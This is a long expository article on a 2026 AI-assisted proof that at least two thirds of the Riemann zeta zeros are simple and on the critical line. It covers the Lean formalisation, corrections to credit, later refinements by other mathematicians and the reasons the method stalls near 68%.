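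Two more referees examined the inequality. Referee Y had to prove it before reading anything else, and in under two minutes produced a differently organised proof, which the first paper adopted. Y then tested the inequality on 100,000 random examples and several hundred designed to break it, and it held every time. In the tests that Alpöge and Furman's 10 August version describes, the two sides were equal only where the theory predicts equality.

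Referee Y assumed that the prime calculation behind the one-half theorem was correct and put the probability that two thirds follows at 93%. Referee X was at least 99% sure of the inequality but put the probability that the whole theorem was correct at only about 40%, because it had not examined that calculation. The earlier referees had examined it, but they were all copies of the same model and could have missed the same error. When the final draft was ready, the coordinator concluded that a person should read it next.

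That draft proved that two thirds of the zeros are distinct points on the line, that half are simple and on the line, and that three quarters are distinct. After the draft began to circulate, other copies of Claude acting as referees noticed that moving the multiple zeros from the matrix $P$ to the matrix $Q$ raises the proven proportion of simple zeros on the line to two thirds and that of distinct zeros to five sixths.

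### What the people contributed

Anthropic describes Sumner's messages as mostly encouragement, variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". That fairly describes their mathematical content. He suggested the starting points for three lines of attack, and all three failed. But his requests changed the course of the work twice. E2 started nineteen minutes after he asked for new directions, and he also asked for the push beyond one half. In the acknowledgments, Claude calls him the paper's human co-author "in every meaningful sense".

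Alpöge and Furman then studied the argument in detail, rederived it independently and compared it with the earlier literature. The main proof became much shorter between the versions of 10 and 11 August. According to Alpöge and Furman's appendix, they condensed the argument, but according to Anthropic's note on the change, Claude revised the paper.

Brian Conrey and Daniel Goldston read the manuscript at short notice and sent comments, but neither took responsibility for the proof. They were well placed to spot an error, since Conrey had held the record for zeros on the line and Goldston had worked on the same problem with the box assumption. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

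### What the Lean proof establishes

The strongest check of the proof is a formal version in Lean. Claude and Eric Easley, another Anthropic employee, wrote the whole proof in Lean and published it in the repository anthropics/zeta-23-lean. Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the system, accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof follows from the rules of Lean's logic, so this check doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the argument.

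The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what it is intended to mean, so the definitions matter. Alpöge and Furman print them in about ten lines. They use the existing zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. The definitions of a nontrivial zero, its multiplicity and the number of zeros between two heights are the usual ones.

A person still has to read these lines carefully. In Mathlib, for instance, the kind of sum that defines $N$ is 0 by convention if infinitely many of its terms are nonzero. If there were infinitely many zeros between $T$ and $2T$, the formal $N$ would be 0 and the theorem would be trivially true. Complex analysis rules this out, because zeta has only finitely many zeros in any bounded part of the strip.

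The formal theorem has no hypotheses beyond $\varepsilon > 0$ and a sufficiently large $T$. The repository proves the explicit formula and the Montgomery–Vaughan inequality rather than assuming them, and it also proves von Mangoldt's count of the zeros and the estimates for primes. Several of these proofs come from PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, an existing Lean project on the prime number theorem. Von Neumann's trace inequality and Sylvester's law for the matrices involved were not yet in Mathlib, so the repository also proves them.

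Lean can also list the axioms on which a theorem depends. Here there are three, all standard:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- Objects that a definition declares equivalent become equal when one groups them into classes.
- One can choose an element from any nonempty collection.

The Lean manual says the third axiom, choice, "magically produces 'data' from a proposition", because it supplies an object without a way to compute it. Mathematicians use this axiom routinely, and it isn't a gap in the proof. Lean marks unfinished proofs with the word "sorry", which would appear as an extra axiom in the list. The theorem also passes comparator, a tool that checks a finished proof against a separate file containing only the intended statement.

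The formalisation covers the bounds of 2/3 and 5/6, the better constants 0.6725 and 0.8362, and the same results for the Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions. The formal statements don't specify how quickly the proportions approach their limits. Two other results in the paper are not fully verified in Lean. Claude checked a stronger bound for an average over many L-functions only by independent derivations, and the limit of about 68.2% on what the method can prove depends on numerical calculations that Lean's kernel doesn't check.

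Lean verifies the theorem, but not the text of the paper. The formal proof of the five-sixths bound differs from the printed one and uses a version of the inequality that includes each zero's multiplicity. The printed paper can therefore contain slips, such as an overly strong bound for some of the mixed terms, without putting the theorem in doubt. Lean also cannot check historical statements, and the August paper's figures for the earlier records are still wrong.

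### Corrections to the credit

The credit given to earlier work changed soon after publication. The 10 August version credited the unconditional evaluation of the sum of squares mainly to Baluyot and colleagues, as the agent searching the literature had, and mentioned Aryan only in passing. The next day's version states that Aryan proved the identity first and that Baluyot and colleagues extended it. Anthropic's announcement did not mention Aryan until Anthropic updated it. Maynard nevertheless praised the announcement for "giving due credit to various previous works".

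The first version listed Claude as the only author and made Claude responsible for any remaining errors. From 11 August, Alpöge and Furman took that responsibility. By 21 August they were the listed authors, with a note that Claude had discovered and written the argument.

In the November paper *Zeros of the Riemann zeta function on the critical line*, Zimeng Ye traces the proof's ingredients back further. Ye asks whether someone could have proved the two-thirds bound 26 years before Claude by combining Bombieri's work on Weil's form with a paper by Murty and Zaharescu.

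## Shorter proofs and extensions since August 2026

About a month after the first version of the August paper, Youness Lamzouri of the Institut Élie Cartan replaced its matrix with a single inequality about finite lists of complex numbers. Lamzouri had found Claude's argument "technically intricate" and its main mechanism hard to see.

Take a list of $N$ complex numbers, possibly with repetitions, that is symmetric under complex conjugation, so that $\bar z$ occurs as often as $z$. Choose a real, even function $\eta$ that vanishes outside a bounded interval and whose square has integral 1. Let $K$ be the Fourier transform of $\eta^2$:

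$$K(\xi) = \int \eta(u)^2 e^{-2\pi i\xi u}\,du.$$

Then the number of simple real points in the list is at least

$$2N - \sum_{z,s} K(z-s)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all $N^2$ ordered pairs. This statement involves neither the zeta function nor the primes. To apply it, one sends each zero $\rho$ with height between 0 and $T$ to the point

$$z = i\left(\rho - \tfrac12\right)\frac{\log T}{2\pi}.$$

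Zeros on the critical line become real numbers, and off-line pairs become conjugate pairs, so the theorem counts exactly the zeros that become simple real points. If $\eta$ is 1 on the interval from $-\frac12$ to $\frac12$, then $K^2$ is the Fejér kernel and the sum is the familiar sum over complex differences, whose value is $\frac43N$.

### Three nested spaces

The proof assigns to each point $z$ the function $f_z(u) = \eta(u)e^{-2\pi iuz}$. For a real point, $|f_z|^2$ has integral 1. For a conjugate pair, the functions have the form $f_z = g + ih$ and $f_{\bar z} = g - ih$, and the integral of $|g|^2$ is 1 more than that of $|h|^2$. The vectors $a$ and $b$ of an off-line pair satisfied the same relation in the August proof.

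The counterpart of the matrix $G$ is the function

$$F(u,v) = \sum_z f_z(u)f_z(v),$$

with the variables $u$ and $v$ in place of the row and column numbers. The integral of $|F|^2$ is the sum of $K(z-s)^2$ over all pairs. A conjugate pair of multiplicity $m$ adds $2m\,[g(u)g(v) - h(u)h(v)]$ to $F$, again one square with each sign.

Suppose the list has $n$ simple real points, $r$ distinct multiple real points and $k$ distinct conjugate pairs. Lamzouri builds three nested spaces of functions. The first, $U$, consists of all linear combinations of the functions for the multiple real points and the $g$'s of the pairs, so it has dimension $r+k$. Adding the functions for the simple real points gives $V$, which has dimension $n+r+k$. Adding the $h$'s gives $W$, which has dimension $n+r+2k$.

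Now choose perpendicular functions $\psi_1, \psi_2, \ldots$ of length 1 that first fill $U$, then the rest of $V$, then the rest of $W$. Let $\alpha_j$ be the coefficient of $F$ along $\psi_j(u)\psi_j(v)$. These coefficients correspond to the diagonal entries of a matrix, and they add up to exactly $N$. By Bessel's inequality, the squares of a function's coefficients along perpendicular directions never add up to more than its whole squared length, so $\sum\alpha_j^2$ is at most the integral of $|F|^2$. Each stage has its own bound:

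| Functions $\psi_j$ | Number | Fact used | Lower bound for the sum of $\alpha_j^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In $U$ | $r+k$ | The $\alpha_j$ add up to at least $2(r+k)$, and $\alpha^2 \ge 4\alpha - 4$ | $2\sum\alpha_j$ |
| Added in $V$ | $n$ | $\alpha^2 \ge 2\alpha - 1$ | $2\sum\alpha_j - n$ |
| Added in $W$ | $k$ | No $\alpha_j$ is positive | $2\sum\alpha_j$ |

In $U$, the multiple real points and the $g$'s contribute their full squared lengths, and the $h$'s subtract at most theirs. The difference is at least the total multiplicity of these points, which is at least twice the dimension of $U$. The functions added in $W$ are perpendicular to everything except the $h$'s, so they add only negative contributions. The last column adds up to $2N - n$, which is therefore at most $\sum K(z-s)^2$, as claimed.

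The August proof also uses the inequalities $(x-1)^2 \ge 0$ and $(x-2)^2 \ge 0$, but it applies them to eigenvalues and needs von Neumann's trace inequality to control how the two parts of the matrix interact. The new proof applies them to diagonal entries in a suitable basis, so Bessel's inequality is enough. It also uses no grid, so it needs no estimate for zeros near the ends of one, and it involves only zeros in the chosen range.

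### From the inequality to the zeros

It remains to evaluate the sum over pairs of zeros, and for this Lamzouri cites the unconditional pair correlation theorem of Baluyot and colleagues. Their sum contains the damping factor

$$w = \frac{4}{4-(\rho-\rho')^2},$$

while the new inequality needs the sum without it. Removing the factor means multiplying each term by $1 - \frac14(\rho-\rho')^2$. In terms of the test function, multiplying by $(\rho-\rho')^2$ amounts to differentiating twice and dividing by $(\log T)^2$. The undamped sum is thus the damped sum for one test function, minus $\frac{1}{4(\log T)^2}$ times the damped sum for its second derivative. The theorem shows that both damped sums are at most a constant times $N$, so the correction vanishes in the limit. With smooth approximations to the cosine window, the total approaches $1.3275N$, and the proportion is again 67.25%.

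The proof is shorter largely because it cites the theorem of Baluyot and colleagues, whereas Alpöge and Furman carry out the whole calculation with primes themselves. Citing the theorem also makes the proof depend on a zero-free region, which Baluyot and colleagues use and the August proof avoids.

The inequality gives two results that are not in the August paper. Adjusting the bounds in the table shows that the number of simple zeros plus the number of zeros on the line is at least $3N - \sum K(z-s)^2$, so the two proportions average at least 83.62%. If only 67.25% of the zeros were simple, practically all zeros would have to be on the line, and vice versa.

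Lamzouri also proves that at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both. The only zeros left out are multiple ones off the line. Such a zero and its mirror image account for at least four zeros but add only one dimension to $U$. The bound $4\alpha-4$ is the tangent to $\alpha^2$ at 2, which suits double zeros on the line but greatly underestimates a square near $4^2$. Taking the tangent at $2+\sqrt2$, about 3.41, penalises the multiple off-line zeros more heavily and gives

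$$\frac{5+2\sqrt2-2(1.3275)}{3+2\sqrt2} = 0.8876.$$

The corresponding figure was 89.08% under the narrow-box assumption, so dropping the assumption lowers it by about a third of a percentage point. Since the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November, 100% of the zeros are known to belong to this group, and the bound on the average shows only that 67.25% are simple.

AxiomProver, an AI system that Axiom Math is developing, translated the argument into Lean from the text of the paper. Its proof of the inequality for finite lists is complete and has no extra assumptions. Its proof of the results about zeta assumes two theorems that have ordinary published proofs: the pair correlation formula of Baluyot and colleagues, and the fact that the number of zeros up to height $T$ grows like $\frac{T}{2\pi}\log T$. Anthropic's Lean proof of the August theorem makes no such assumptions.

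### Could someone have proved it in 2000?

The November 2026 paper proves the two-thirds bound by combining Enrico Bombieri's paper on Weil's form with a paper by M. Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu on the pair correlation of zeros for a wide class of functions that includes zeta. According to Ye, someone could have combined the two in the spring of 2000, when Bombieri lectured on his work at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and Murty and Zaharescu were there finishing their paper.

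From Bombieri, Ye takes the argument about signs. The zeros define a symmetric operator $\mathcal A$, the counterpart of $G$, which comes from a matrix made of small blocks. A real point of multiplicity $m$ gives the block $(m)$, and a conjugate pair gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & m \\ m & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

which is $m$ times the matrix $J$ that swaps two coordinates. As in the August proof, each block adds at most one positive eigenvalue. From Murty and Zaharescu comes the method for evaluating the sum over pairs of zeros, which isolates each prime power in its own interval.

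The step that joins them is a compact version of the rank–trace inequality. Let $P$ be the part of $\mathcal A$ from the $n$ simple real points and $Q = Q_+ - Q_-$ the rest, split into its positive and negative parts. Let $E$ be the projection onto the directions in which $P$ is not 0. Its rank is at most $n$, and $P$ has trace $n$. Expanding $\|P - Q_- - E\|^2 \ge 0$ gives

$$\|P-Q_-\|^2 \ge 2\operatorname{tr}(EP) - 2\operatorname{tr}(EQ_-) - \operatorname{rank}P \ge n - 2\operatorname{tr}Q_-.$$

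This replaces von Neumann's inequality. The argument for the positive part is the same as in August. $Q$ has at most $\frac12(N-n)$ positive eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue $x$ satisfies $x^2 \ge 4x-4$. Together the two bounds imply that the sum of squares is at least $2N-n$.

The answer is mathematically convincing. The paper is short, it cites only the two older papers, and the best window had been known since the 1970s. But Ye credits neither older paper with the joining step, which compares the number of positive eigenvalues with the sum of squares. That comparison is the new idea in the August proof, and it is much easier to find once one knows that it works. Bombieri was counting negative eigenvalues, and no one showed how pair correlation could detect zeros on the line until 2025.

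The choice of 2000 is also somewhat arbitrary. The number theory in the August proof dates from 1974 or earlier, and the linear algebra is older. By the same standard, the theorem was within reach in the mid-1970s, but for about fifty years nobody had a reason to combine these tools.

### Dirichlet L-functions

The August theorem also covers a family of functions that number theorists use to study primes in arithmetic progressions, such as those that leave remainder 1 or 3 on division by 4. A Dirichlet character modulo $q$ is a function $\chi$ on the whole numbers that repeats with period $q$, satisfies $\chi(mn) = \chi(m)\chi(n)$, and is 0 exactly when $n$ shares a factor with $q$. Its other values are complex numbers of absolute value 1. The L-function of $\chi$ is

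$$L(s,\chi) = \sum_{n\ge1}\frac{\chi(n)}{n^s}.$$

For $q = 4$ there is a character with $\chi(1) = 1$ and $\chi(3) = -1$, and its L-function is

$$1 - \frac1{3^s} + \frac1{5^s} - \frac1{7^s} + \cdots.$$

A character is primitive if it doesn't come from a character with a smaller modulus. Changing the character above to 0 at multiples of 3 gives a character modulo 12 and multiplies the L-function by $1 + 3^{-s}$. The zeros of this factor all have real part 0, so the zeros inside the critical strip stay the same. This is why Ye can state the result for every Dirichlet L-function, while Alpöge and Furman state it for primitive characters.

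For each fixed primitive character $\chi$ modulo $q$, at least 67.25% of the zeros of $L(s,\chi)$ in the critical strip are simple and on the critical line, and at least 83.62% are distinct. The proof is nearly the same as for zeta, with $\chi(n)\Lambda(n)$ replacing $\Lambda(n)$ in the explicit formula. Because $|\chi(n)|$ is 1 except at multiples of the primes dividing $q$, the sum of squares over prime powers changes only by a bounded amount. If $\chi$ takes complex values, the zeros need not be symmetric about the real axis, but the proof needs only their symmetry about the critical line, which still follows from the functional equation. The character is fixed because the height from which the bounds hold can depend on $q$.

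Averaging over many characters gives larger proportions. For a single function, pairs of neighbouring prime powers limit the bandwidth to 1. With many characters, the products $\chi(n)\overline{\chi(m)}$ for different $n$ and $m$ largely cancel when summed over $\chi$. Alpöge and Furman use all primitive characters with modulus $q$ up to $Q$, give each the weight $(1-q/Q)^2$, and estimate the cancellation with a form of the large sieve, a standard inequality for such sums. This raises the permitted bandwidth to $\frac32$. On average, at least 81.1% of the zeros are then simple and on the line, and at least 90.5% are distinct.

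These two figures have weaker support than the rest of the paper, because it only outlines the argument for them and leaves them out of the Lean proof. They depend on a large-sieve constant of about 1.263, which also appears to be new. In 2020, Andrés Chirre, Felipe Gonçalves and David de Laat showed that 93.5% of the zeros are simple in a differently weighted average, but they assumed that all the zeros of these L-functions lie on the critical line. Two 2026 papers, *Simple and distinct zeros in a prime-modulus Dirichlet family from near-microscopic to polylogarithmic heights* and *Gevrey localization for simple and distinct zeros in a prime-modulus Dirichlet family*, treat the related case in which all the characters have the same prime modulus.

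### Zeros of the derivative

Another extension concerns the completed zeta function

$$\xi(s) = \tfrac12 s(s-1)\,\pi^{-s/2}\,\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac s2\right)\zeta(s).$$

The extra factors remove the trivial zeros and the infinite value at $s=1$, so the zeros of $\xi$ are exactly the nontrivial zeros of zeta. The functional equation becomes $\xi(s) = \xi(1-s)$. Differentiating it gives $\xi'(s) = -\xi'(1-s)$, so the zeros of $\xi'$ also come in mirrored pairs, and the argument about positive eigenvalues applies to them.

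Alpöge and Furman find that simple zeros on the line make up at least 85.8% of the zeros of $\xi'$. Replacing the flat window with the polynomial

$$1 - \tfrac{7}{100}(2s)^2 - \tfrac{51}{200}(2s)^4$$

raises this to 86.9%. The proportions of distinct zeros are 92.9% and 93.4%. Unlike the averages over L-functions, the bounds for simple zeros on the line have complete Lean proofs.

The proportions exceed those for zeta because differentiation tends to even out the gaps between zeros. Fewer pairs lie very close together, and the sum of squares with the flat window falls from $1.333N$ to about $1.142N$.

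The earlier unconditional bound for simple zeros of $\xi'$ on the line was 79.9%, which Conrey proved in 1989. David Farmer, Steven Gonek and Yoonbok Lee obtained 85.8% in 2014 by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and the August argument removes that assumption, as it does for zeta. Wu had already reached 86.96% for zeros of $\xi'$ on the line, whether or not they are simple, and the August argument does not improve that record. The Riemann hypothesis implies that all zeros of $\xi'$ are on the line. Under it, the best of these bounds for the proportion that are simple is now 88.25%, proved by Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat.

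### Small gains from overlapping zeros

Other mathematicians began to improve the constant for zeta almost at once. A public code repository by a user named ainta gave 67.3% on 11 August, the day after the date on the first version of the paper. Most of these improvements start from the fact that the contributions of different zeros overlap. The bound of 67.25% would be exact only if there were no overlap, but some is unavoidable when $N$ zeros lie on a stretch of line $N$ average gaps long.

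Two simple zeros on the line contribute 1 each to the sum of squares, plus $2K(x)^2$ as a pair, where $x$ is the distance between them in average gaps. For the flat window, $K$ is 0 at every whole number except 0, so evenly spaced zeros add nothing extra. For the cosine window, two zeros one average gap apart add about 0.006 extra. Lamzouri's inequality discards terms of this kind. *Proportions of the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) keeps one and improves slightly on 67.25%.

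Knausgård made the idea more effective in October. Suppose that the overlaps among the $n$ simple zeros on the line always add up to at least $xn - bN$, for some constants $x$ and $b$. If the sum of squares is $CN$, then

$$CN \ge 2N - n + xn - bN, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{2-C-b}{1-x}\,N.$$

A computer search established an inequality for any eight consecutive zeros that are not too close together, and summing it along the line gives $x = 0.008722$ and $b = 0.004389$. The proof treats very close zeros separately, in pairs. The window has to produce enough overlap without raising $C$ too much. The resulting bound is 67.35%, which guarantees about 0.6 of a zero more than the August bound in a group of 600 zeros.

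A similar inequality for seven consecutive zeros accounts for multiplicity, because a double zero overlaps twice as strongly with its neighbours as a simple one. This gives a lower bound of 83.90% for the proportion of distinct zeros, up from 83.69% in an earlier 2026 paper by Knausgård titled *More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function are distinct*. It follows that at least 67.80% of the zeros are simple, whether or not they lie on the critical line. The Lean proofs of these bounds include the number theory but take the results of three computer searches as axioms.

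In *More than 8/9 zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, Cobeli and Zaharescu (2026) applied the same idea to zeros that are simple, on the line, or both. Their inequality for seven consecutive points reduces to a check over a six-dimensional region of possible gaps. They divided the region into boxes and completed the check by computer. Their inequality raises Lamzouri's 88.76% to 88.89%, just above 8/9. Knausgård reached 88.93% in the same month.

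One report from August claims a much larger proportion of simple zeros on the line, 79.62%. It uses traces of powers of the matrix up to the sixth. According to Knausgård, its authors class it as a candidate whose analytic part still needs verification. Alpöge and Furman obtain bounds from higher powers only by assuming an unproved hypothesis about those traces.

*Simple critical zeros and distinct zeros of the Riemann zeta function in short intervals* (2026) extends Lamzouri's inequality to the zeros at heights between $T$ and $T + T^\theta$. For every fixed $\theta$ between 0 and 1, it gives an explicit positive lower bound for the proportion of these zeros that are distinct. At $\theta = \frac12$ and $T = 10^{12}$, the range has length one million, which is one millionth of the length of the range from $T$ to $2T$.

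### Simple zeros once the hypothesis is available

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis left whether the zeros are simple as the open part of the August theorem, and made stronger methods available. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (Xu, November 2026) assumes the hypothesis and proves that at least 71.27% of the zeros are simple. The previous best result under that assumption was 19/27, or 70.37%, from 2013.

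| Proportion of zeros that are | August and September | October, without the hypothesis | November, with the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple and on the line | 67.25% | 67.35% (Knausgård) | 71.27% (Xu) |
| distinct | 83.62% | 83.90% (Knausgård) | 85.36% (Xu) |
| simple, on the line, or both | 88.76% (Lamzouri) | 88.93% (Knausgård) | 100% |

Xu combines Montgomery's pair correlation argument with a mollifier method due to Conrey, Ghosh and Gonek, and applies both at the same zero. Fix a zero $\rho$ of multiplicity $m$ and add up the Fejér weights of all the zeros around it. With every zero on the line, no weight is negative, and $\rho$ itself contributes $m$. The explicit formula gives the total in terms of a sum over prime powers, $J(\rho)$, so that

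$$m \le 1 - 2\operatorname{Re}J(\rho)$$

up to a small error. At a multiple zero, the real part of $J$ is therefore at most $-\frac12$. The derivative $\zeta'$ is also 0 there, and so is $F(\rho) = \zeta'(\rho)M(\rho)/\log(T/2\pi)$ for any mollifier $M$.

For any $t \ge 0$, it follows that the quantity

$$1 - F(\rho) - t\left(J(\rho)+\tfrac12\right)$$

has real part at least 1 at every multiple zero, up to the same error. The average of its squared absolute value over all the zeros is thus an upper bound for the proportion that are not simple. Using $F$ alone gives the old 19/27, and using $J$ alone, suitably scaled, gives Montgomery's 2/3. Using both gives 70.54%, because $J$ contains some information about multiplicity that $F$ does not. The new calculation in the paper is the average of $F$ times the conjugate of $J$, in which $J$ includes prime powers far beyond the length of the mollifier.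 Better kernels, several mollifiers and averages of higher powers account for the rest of the gain.

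## Why the method stops near two thirds

Since August, mathematicians have raised the unconditional bound of 67.25% by only about 0.1 percentage points. Most of the remaining third is out of reach for any argument that uses only the trace and the sum of squares at bandwidth 1.

### No better window

With the August inequality, a window $\psi$ gives the bound $2 - R(\psi)$. The cosine window has the smallest $R$, 1.3275, so no other window can beat 67.25%. Lamzouri's proof leads to the same minimisation problem, so replacing the matrix with functions doesn't improve the bound.

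Knausgård's 67.35% is consistent with this, because it adds a contribution from the overlaps between zeros. The window used for this result has a slightly larger $R$, about 1.3279, and would give only 67.21% without the overlaps. However well one estimates the overlaps among simple zeros, this window can't give more than 67.383%.

### A ceiling of 68.2%

A broader limit applies to all windows. At bandwidth 1, the sum of squares depends on the zeros only through Montgomery's function $F(\alpha)$ for $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $F(\alpha)$ is close to $\alpha$, apart from a narrow spike at 0. Any arrangement of points with the same $F$ between −1 and 1 would give the same trace and the same sum of squares for every window. If such an arrangement had only 68.2% simple points, no argument based on these quantities alone could guarantee that more than 68.2% of the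 zeros of zeta are simple.

Alpöge and Furman describe a random mixture of arrangements that does this almost exactly. Each arrangement repeats with some period $M$, and its points are simple or double, with total multiplicity $M$ in each period. If the points in one period are at $\xi_i$ with multiplicities $d_i$, then matching $F$ means that the average of

$$\left|\sum_i d_i\,e^{2\pi ij\xi_i/M}\right|^2$$

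over the mixture must be $j$ for each $j$ from 1 to $M-1$.

For $M = 2$ there is only one condition, and the average must be 1. Two evenly spaced simple points give $|1-1|^2 = 0$, and one double point gives $2^2 = 4$. A mixture of three quarters simple pairs and one quarter double points averages 1. A larger share of double points would raise the average above 1, because no arrangement contributes less than 0, so the smallest possible share of simple points is 75%.

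With a longer period, there are more frequencies to test and more possible arrangements. Alpöge and Furman's mixture has period 256, so it must satisfy 255 conditions. It solves a linear programme, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and 68.183% of its points are simple. A valid bound can't exceed the share of simple points in any arrangement, so its average over the mixture is at most 68.183%. The mixture matches $F$ only at the sampled frequencies, but a further estimate controls the frequencies in between. The resulting ceiling is below 68.19% for both the flat and the cosine window. Easley found this ceiling after the theorem, and Stephen McAleer sharpened it.

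Lean's kernel doesn't check the whole proof of the ceiling. A separate program enclosed the 255 averages using interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with an interval certain to contain the exact one. The kernel assumes these intervals are correct and uses them to check that every average is within $3\times10^{-40}$ of the required value. It also checks the estimate for the frequencies in between. The paper gives a one-line argument for the averaging step. None of this affects the two-thirds theorem, whose Lean proof doesn't use the ceiling.

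Alpöge and Furman's mixture isn't public, so Knausgård computed a new one from their description. The search alternated between solving the linear programme and looking for an arrangement that would improve it. The new mixture has a slightly smaller share of simple points, 0.6818276 compared with 0.6818287, so the August mixture wasn't quite the best possible. Two independent programs certify the new one, and its data are public. It also shows that, with any sufficiently smooth window, the refined method that uses overlaps can give at most 68.185% for simple zeros on the line and 84.093% for distinct zeros.

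The gap between 67.25% and the ceiling is about 0.93 percentage points, and Knausgård's bound closes about a ninth of it. Nobody knows whether any argument reaches the ceiling. Arguments that use a different kind of information can exceed it. An example is Xu's 71.27% for simple zeros, which uses the values of $\zeta'$ at the zeros.

### Beyond bandwidth one

A larger bandwidth would help a great deal. Montgomery conjectured that $F(\alpha)$ is close to 1 for every $\alpha \ge 1$. If so, the flat window with bandwidth $\lambda \ge 1$ gives a sum of squares, divided by $N$, of

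$$\frac1\lambda\left[1 + 2\int_0^1\alpha\left(1-\frac\alpha\lambda\right)d\alpha + 2\int_1^\lambda\left(1-\frac\alpha\lambda\right)d\alpha\right] = 1 + \frac{1}{3\lambda^2}.$$

The 1 in the bracket comes from the spike at 0. Subtracting the total from 2 shows that at least $1 - 1/(3\lambda^2)$ of the zeros would be simple and on the line.

| Bandwidth $\lambda$ | Proportion if Montgomery's conjecture holds |
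|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% (already proved) |
| 1.1 | 72.5% |
| 1.5 | 85.2% |
| 2 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 96.3% |

The obstacle is the sum over pairs of different prime powers, which is small compared with $N$ only up to bandwidth 1. For example, at $T = 10^{12}$ and $\lambda = 1.1$, the largest primes in the calculation are about $2.1\times10^{12}$. If two such primes differ by 2, the phase difference between their waves changes by less than one radian between heights $T$ and $2T$.

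The total then depends on how many such pairs there are. For primes that differ by 2, the Hardy–Littlewood conjectures predict about $1.32\,x/(\log x)^2$ pairs up to $x$. In October 2026, *The Hardy-Littlewood asymptotic for prime pairs of fixed even difference* derived predictions of this kind, but only by assuming another conjecture, about averages of ratios of zeta values. A prediction for one fixed difference wouldn't be enough for the present method, because many differences contribute at once.

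### Higher moments

Another way to learn more about $G$ would be to calculate the sums of the third, fourth and higher powers of its eigenvalues. Divided by the number of eigenvalues, these sums are called moments. Random matrix theory suggests that, for the flat window at bandwidth 1, the first four moments are

$$1,\qquad \tfrac43,\qquad 2,\qquad \tfrac{13}{4}.$$

The first two are known. Alpöge and Furman work out what the others would give if the prediction is correct.

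The aim is to find an upper bound on the number of eigenvalues that are zero or negative. Suppose a polynomial $p$ satisfies $p(x)^2 \ge 1$ for every $x \le 0$. Each eigenvalue that is zero or negative then adds at least 1 to the sum of $p(x)^2$ over all the eigenvalues, and each positive eigenvalue adds at least 0. The average of $p(x)^2$ over all the eigenvalues is therefore an upper bound on the share that are zero or negative.

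With two moments, the best choice is $p(x) = 1 - \frac34x$. The average of its square is

$$1 - \tfrac32\cdot1 + \tfrac9{16}\cdot\tfrac43 = \tfrac14,$$

so at least three quarters of the eigenvalues are positive, the same result as from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With four moments, the best choice is

$$p(x) = 1 - \tfrac74x + \tfrac23x^2,$$

and the average of its square is $\frac5{36}$. At least $\frac{31}{36}N$ eigenvalues would then be positive. Since $s_1 \ge 2n_+ - N$, at least $\frac{13}{18}$ of the zeros, or 72.2%, would be simple and on the line. For $N = 600$, that is at least 434 zeros instead of 400. If every moment had its predicted value, the limit on nonpositive eigenvalues would shrink to 0 and the proportion would be 100%.

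The primes don't give these moments unconditionally at full bandwidth. The fourth moment compares products of two prime powers, $n_1n_2$ and $m_1m_2$, which can reach about $T^2$. If two products near $T^2$ differ by less than about $T$, their waves stay nearly in step from $T$ to $2T$. Evaluating the sum would require knowing how often products of two prime powers lie a given distance apart, a harder problem of the Hardy–Littlewood type.

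The method that gives the second moment at every bandwidth below 1 also gives the third moment below $\frac23$ and the fourth below $\frac12$. But at bandwidth $\frac12$ the matrix has about $N/2$ rows and therefore at most about $N/2$ positive eigenvalues. If all the zeros were off the line, their $N/2$ pairs could account for all of these eigenvalues. Counting positive eigenvalues at that bandwidth therefore cannot show that any zeros lie on the line, however many moments are known.

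The third moment at full bandwidth does follow from the Riemann hypothesis. It enters through the inequality

$$1 \ge \frac m2 + \frac{2m^2-m^3}{18} + \frac49\,[m=1],$$

where the last term is $\frac49$ for a simple zero and 0 otherwise. The two sides are equal for $m = 1$, 2 and 3. Adding up the inequality over the distinct zeros gives a lower bound for their number in terms of the second and third moments and the number of simple zeros. Alpöge and Furman combined it with the older bound of 19/27 for simple zeros and obtained 85.08% for distinct zeros, up from 84.77%. Xu's 85.36% has since overtaken this.

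### The full pair correlation conjecture

Montgomery's full pair correlation conjecture also leads to 100%, by an argument that doesn't need a matrix. It predicts that, for any fixed $\lambda > 0$, the number of pairs of zeros whose heights differ by more than 0 and at most $\lambda$ average gaps is close to

$$N\int_0^\lambda\bigl(1-k(u)\bigr)\,du,$$

where $k$ is the Fejér kernel. If zeros ignored one another, the integrand would be 1. The subtracted term expresses repulsion, which makes pairs at small distances rare.

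Goldston and colleagues compare this prediction with an unconditional estimate that Akio Fujii obtained by Selberg's method. Slide an interval $\lambda$ average gaps long up the critical strip and square the number of zeros in it. Fujii's estimate shows that the average of this square is $\lambda^2$, with an error that becomes negligible compared with $\lambda$ as $\lambda$ grows. Squaring the number counts the ordered pairs in the interval, including coinciding pairs. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives

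$$\frac DN + (\text{contribution of pairs at different heights}) = \lambda + \text{a small error},$$

where $D$ is again the number of coinciding pairs. Without repulsion, the pairs at different heights would contribute $\lambda$. Under the conjecture they contribute about $\lambda - 1$, because the subtracted term integrates to 1 over the whole real line. So $D/N$ must tend to 1. The bound $N_0^s \ge 2N - D$ then shows that 100% of the zeros, in the limit, are simple and on the line.

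The conjecture concerns only differences in height, but it determines the horizontal position of almost all zeros because the two zeros in an off-line pair have the same height.

### Functions with zeros off the line

A standard test for a method in this subject is to apply it to functions that resemble zeta but have zeros off the critical line. The Davenport–Heilbronn function is

$$f(s) = 1 + \frac{\xi}{2^s} - \frac{\xi}{3^s} - \frac1{4^s} + \frac1{6^s} + \frac{\xi}{7^s} - \cdots, \qquad \xi \approx 0.284,$$

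with coefficients that repeat with period 5. It has a functional equation like zeta's, but no Euler product, and one of its zeros is near $0.8085 + 85.70i$. An Epstein zeta function is a sum such as

$$\sum_{(m,n)\ne(0,0)}\frac{1}{(m^2+5n^2)^s}$$
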